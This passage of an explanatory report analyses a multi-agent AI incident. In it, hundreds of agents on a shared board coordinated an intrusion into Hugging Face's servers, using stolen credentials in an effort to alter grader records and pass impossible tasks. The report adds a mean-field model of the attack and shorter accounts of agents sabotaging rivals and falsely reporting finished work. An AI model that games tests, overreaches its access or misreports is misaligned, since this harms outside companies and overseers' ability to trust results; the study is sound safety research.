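These rules sometimes worked well. In one case described by Wijk and colleagues, an agent called B owned a file that its team needed in a shared store. The file disappeared and B stopped replying. Another agent, D, had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to the store. D weighed breaking this rule against leaving the file missing, and looked up what an earlier agent had done in a similar situation. It then announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and agreed not to write to the store.

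In other cases the rules did little to restrain the agents. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave it messages, but none ever did. Five hours later a different agent, struggling with the length of the main message list, had the same idea, apparently independently. It asked its correspondents to use the new folder, and after some hours they did. Later, another agent inspected a third agent's mailbox about seven minutes after it appeared and copied the idea, reasoning that a short list would be easier to read. Unlike the words in the naming game, which are all equally good, the mailbox convention had a practical advantage, but nobody else adopted it the first time.

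Agents also noticed that anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then started signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

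The agents used the board more to share information than to direct one another, and formal coordination made up only a small part of the traffic. By Wijk and colleagues' automated count, 37,386 messages contained information or ideas, 19,261 contained questions or requests, and 3,810 dealt with coordination.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. That would be an emergent capability in Hammond and colleagues' sense. However, nobody tested this judgement by running the same agents for as long without a board.

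### Who directed the work

PHASEONE[big] had no official authority over the other agents, but it had a predecessor's notes, a large budget and a willingness to delegate. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment traceable to PHASEONE[big].

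With a sample of only 30, the share among all the agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, assuming the sample was random. An agent that received an assignment may not have carried it out, or might have done the same thing without it.

Different agents took the lead as the work changed. JAN183411, the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, became a leading coordinator of the attack on the company. It assigned other agents to different parts of the attack, as did an agent called LILY. PHASEONE[big], which was not a main coordinator of this attack, sent some assignments on the chance that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym programs, and seemed to disengage when other agents found no connection.

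All the main coordinators had stopped running by early on 12 July, and the attack soon declined. Whether it declined because they stopped cannot be determined from the record, since there were other possible causes. A large share of the ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced little information about the grader. An experiment could isolate the coordinators' effect by removing only them from one group and the same number of ordinary agents from another.

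### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help the group but ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left.

An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to honour its commitment, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result could help hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it reasoned that continuity and fairness favoured going ahead, and it apparently did. This looks like an intention in Bratman's sense, since the agent gave its earlier promise some weight when it reconsidered.

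Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget. Others told it to make the sacrifice, and it agreed after concluding that its prospects might already be close to zero.

These agents gave up something for the group, but perhaps not much, because an agent that has an impossible task and believes it is disqualified has little to lose by helping. An agent that still expected to pass would be a harder test. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments was closer to that position. It had been willing to propose the idea and let others try it, but it decided that running the experiment was too dangerous for its own task and removed its preparations minutes before submitting its answer.

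### Joining and refusing

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents as active on the board during the attack. Over 90% of these agents joined the attack, most of them quickly. Among all agents that ever used the board, the share was lower, about 57%, because many had stopped running before the attack took off.

Neither figure measures how likely a random agent would be to join. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. Those that found it were usually looking for a way round an impossible task. OpenAI found that agents with harder tasks and larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The 90% therefore applies to persistent agents that were already trying to cheat.

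Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This resembles the behaviour in the conformity experiments, though an agent may cite its peers to justify something it would have done without them.

Clear refusals were rare. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another found that it could delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but continued to use stolen login details. In a third case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as a form of manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. The board's rules could therefore restrain an agent, but only if another agent objected.

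A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead. A rule requiring agents to report promptly to their partners would not have protected Hugging Face, because the partners contributed to the problem.

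### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of similar boards during training since May, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

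They took no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They caught errors in the agents' analysis, expected that others remained, and could not rule out deliberate deception. They also noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

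The basic counts are the strongest part of the evidence. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Claims about the agents' motives are weaker because they depend on AI readers interpreting what other AI agents wrote.

### A mean-field model of the attack

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the decision to join. A mean-field game is a mean-field model in which each agent also plans ahead and chooses what is best for itself, given what it expects the population to do.

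The model starts from the agents' belief about the grader. Let *π* be the probability an agent gives to the grader checking how it obtained its flag. A poisoned agent that does nothing then expects to pass with probability 1 − *π*. Attacking might let it change the evidence against it, but might also get it caught. The other quantities are:

- *ψ*, the rate at which an attacker can expect to fix its own record.
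- *η*, the rate at which it expects to be caught, which would cost it any chance of passing.
- *a*, which sets how quickly attackers find a general method that would help every agent on the board.
- *ε*, the weight an agent gives to that shared benefit.
- *M*, the share of all the agents that are on the board at the time.

Fixing the record raises the chance of passing from 1 − *π* to 1, a gain of *π*. Getting caught loses the 1 − *π* that the agent already had. Adding the shared benefit, an attack is worthwhile at a given moment if:

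*π*(*ψ* + *εaM*) > (1 − *π*)*η*

This gives a threshold for the belief, where *M*ₘₐₓ is the largest value that *M* reaches:

*π*\*\* = *η* / (*η* + *ψ* + *εaM*ₘₐₓ)

Graber proves that no agent attacks if *π* is at or below this threshold, whatever the others do. Here are some invented numbers:

| Situation | *η* | *ψ* | *εaM*ₘₐₓ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30% |
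| Records are much harder to change | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Nobody can change the records | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Agents expect to be caught much sooner | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 75% |

At the starting point, an agent that thinks there is a 20% chance of a check does not attack Hugging Face, because it will probably pass anyway. If every agent thinks the chance is 50%, they all attack. Between 30% and 37.5%, only some of them may attack. Above the upper limit, *η* / (*η* + *ψ*), an attack is worthwhile even without the shared benefit.

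A more credible check can therefore make an attack more likely if the agents can reach the evidence. In the model, OpenAI could prevent the attack by convincing agents that nobody checks, but then the test could not detect cheating. Putting the records out of reach prevents the attack at any belief short of certainty, provided that attacking carries some risk. This is almost true by definition, since changing the records is the only benefit of attacking in the model, but it does show that a designer can remove this motive without knowing exactly what the agents believe.

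### What the model fits

Graber compared the model with the published timeline of 1,206 agents, 684 of which have a recorded attack. For about 32 hours, roughly 22% of the agents on the board at any time were attacking. The share then rose to 92% over about 13 hours. The basic model did not reproduce the 32-hour plateau, and it predicted the overall course of the attack less accurately than an S-shaped curve with no theory behind it.

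In Graber's revised version, shown in the last column, agents have different beliefs about the grader, and six public discoveries each make attacking more useful. The agents do not know in advance when the discoveries will happen. They also do not affect one another, so each decides whether the latest discovery makes an attack worthwhile for itself.

| | Record | Basic model | Different beliefs and public discoveries |
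|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking during the plateau | 22% | No plateau | 21% |
| Time on 11 July when half were attacking | 09:30 | 09:30 | 11:30 |
| Most agents starting in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Share attacking near the end | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Typical error in the share that had joined so far | | 5.4 points | 2.1 points |

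The later version is about twice as accurate as the simple S-shaped curve, which has a typical error of 4.3 points. The later version works much like Granovetter's crowd. Some agents are nearly certain that there is a check, and they attack from the start and form the plateau. Each discovery then lowers the threshold and brings in another group, while agents that hardly believe in a check never join. In the basic model, all the agents share one belief, so too many cross the threshold in the same hour.

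The model describes one episode well, but it is weak evidence about the next one because Graber chose its parameters to fit the record and took the times of the discoveries from the same record. Nobody has measured what the agents believed, but the transcripts could be used to test the model, which implies that about a fifth of the agents were almost certain of a check.

The model also treats agents as responding to the board as a whole. Wijk and colleagues counted nearly 25,000 messages addressed to particular agents, so personal requests may also have mattered. Graber suggests comparing agents that arrived at the same time with the same remaining budget. If those that had received assignments from a coordinator joined earlier, the model leaves out something important. Graber could not make this comparison because the public timeline does not record assignments.

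### The agents the model leaves out

Graber also tried to have the model generate the discoveries itself, at a rate that rose with the number of agents attacking. This failed for two reasons. If nobody is attacking, nobody is searching, so the hope of a discovery cannot start an attack. And once agents expect a discovery, many wait for others to make it. In one set of simulations, attackers' capabilities typically improved 20 hours after the surge that the improvement was supposed to cause.

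In the real incident, a few agents made the discoveries. PHASEONE10841 asked the board for Hugging Face login details. The agent that took up this request found them, and later found the first way to read data from the company's servers. JAN183411 made the next major breakthrough. Graber estimates that about a dozen agents made the important advances, around a hundred reproduced them and made them easier to use, and about 700 used the results.

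A mean-field model averages over interchangeable agents, so it cannot explain why one of them succeeded at 04:40 on a particular morning. If that agent had stopped running a few hours earlier, the surge might have come much later or not at all. Graber suggests a model in which a few influential agents make discoveries and a large population responds to them, but has not built one.

A forecaster might therefore be able to estimate how a crowd of agents would respond to a breakthrough, but not when one would come. The general kind of behaviour was easier to foresee. OpenAI's report describes agents leaving messages for one another in the same kind of storage in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing this again, but the staff decided they did not need to stop it.

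### Joint intention or parallel self-interest?

The agents had separate tasks, but the same method of fooling the grader would have worked for all of them. This could have led them to form a joint intention, or hundreds of agents may just have pursued the same thing, each for itself.

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

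| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to a task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are accurate, they suggest that most agents joined to get something that would help with their own tasks. The agents could still have had a joint intention, since they can share a project that each finds useful, just as Bratman's legislators pass a law together for different reasons. Whether they had one depends on whether they were committed to one another's part in the project.

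The smaller teams provide some evidence that they were. D kept to the ownership rule until it had given the others a chance to object, and B accepted the change when it returned. At the end of the attack, one agent found that a login no longer worked and reported this to the board, although it had no further use for the login. Cohen and Levesque's theory requires this of a team member who learns that a goal has become impossible.

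The attack as a whole looks less like this. Of the 163 agents that first read the board after the fifth of Graber's six discoveries, 87% joined, with a median delay of about 18 minutes. That is enough time to pick a job from a list, but hardly enough to reach agreement with hundreds of partners. With so many agents coming and going, and no reliable way to tell who had posted a message, few could have had the mutual belief that a joint persistent goal requires.

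Pure self-interest also describes the real agents poorly. They mostly posted what they found, often with no clear benefit to themselves, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Graber's simulated agents, by contrast, waited for one another's discoveries even though they gave considerable weight to the shared benefit.

Training may explain some of this. OpenAI had taught its models to divide work among several agents using an official collaboration tool. It later found that, in rare cases during training, agents had also learned to use improvised channels and training had reinforced this. An agent with this habit might accept an assignment from any agent that sounded like a coordinator. It would look cooperative without being committed to a particular group or goal.

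The best reading is probably that some small teams had joint intentions, at least in the predictive sense, within a much larger crowd of agents that had similar individual goals and a habit of helping. The existing transcripts could test this further. Graber counts 28 agents that stopped attacking while still running. If most of them told their partners why, that would support a joint commitment, whereas if they left without explaining, it would suggest that they had used the board only while it was useful to them.

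### Lessons from this and similar incidents

Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares the OpenAI case with two others in the foundation's early response, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In one, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggests that such behaviour is not limited to one company's models. In the other, human hackers broke a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. That case is almost the reverse of OpenAI's, because the hackers had the whole plan from the beginning and the agents had only pieces of it.

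Anderson's main lesson, like that of the security experiments, is that safe agents can form an unsafe group. The hacking campaign supports this well, because each task could pass a check on its own. The OpenAI case is less clear, because the agents that found the board were mostly misbehaving already. Reading about their peers' actions may have made them behave worse, or only given them an excuse. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in its products. A test of this tendency would need to include messages from other agents to predict what a group would do.

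Anderson also warns that many copies of a model can go wrong together, even without a hidden goal that they pursue everywhere, because the same impossible task or persuasive message can push them all in the same direction. The incident fits this well, since nearly all the attackers ran on one model. One remedy Anderson suggests is to monitor agents with a different model, preferably from a different family.

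The claim that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals has less support. Anderson argues that agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help, and therefore to form groups. But this group's goal stayed much the same even as its methods became far more ambitious, and for most members the goal was still to pass a test.

Preventing cooperation altogether would also have drawbacks. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents with conflicting instructions about a shared codebase tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to sabotage. Developers therefore have to train agents to work with legitimate partners, refuse unauthorised ones and tolerate rivals. At the depot, an agent should help with a stranded van's parcels if its firm has agreed, but refuse if the same partners propose blocking the loading bay.

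### Moltbook and "Agents of Chaos"

Agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, posted about religion, consciousness and their human owners, and replied to each other. It is unclear how much of this was spontaneous group behaviour, because people had set up the agents and could tell them what to post. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI agent. A popular post might therefore have been chosen by an agent, requested by its owner or written by a person pretending to be an agent.

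The OpenAI record is much better in this respect because investigators could read the agents' instructions and reasoning, and trace most messages back to the agents that sent them. To learn as much from Moltbook, a researcher would need each agent's instructions and a record of when its owner stepped in. Without these, researchers can see which topics spread on the site but can rarely tell whose intentions caused them to spread.

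*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) falls between observation and experiment. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had lasting memory, email accounts, a group chat and control of their own computers. Some behaved like ordinary users, and others tried to cause trouble. The study describes eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information, or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

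These cases show that problems from controlled experiments also appear when agents have real tools and more time. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the cases cannot show how often they happen in normal use. An agent that obeys a stranger has the same weakness as the office assistants that let the wrong colleague cancel a promise. A false report of success may be worse in a group, since the other agents may stop working on a job that nobody has done.
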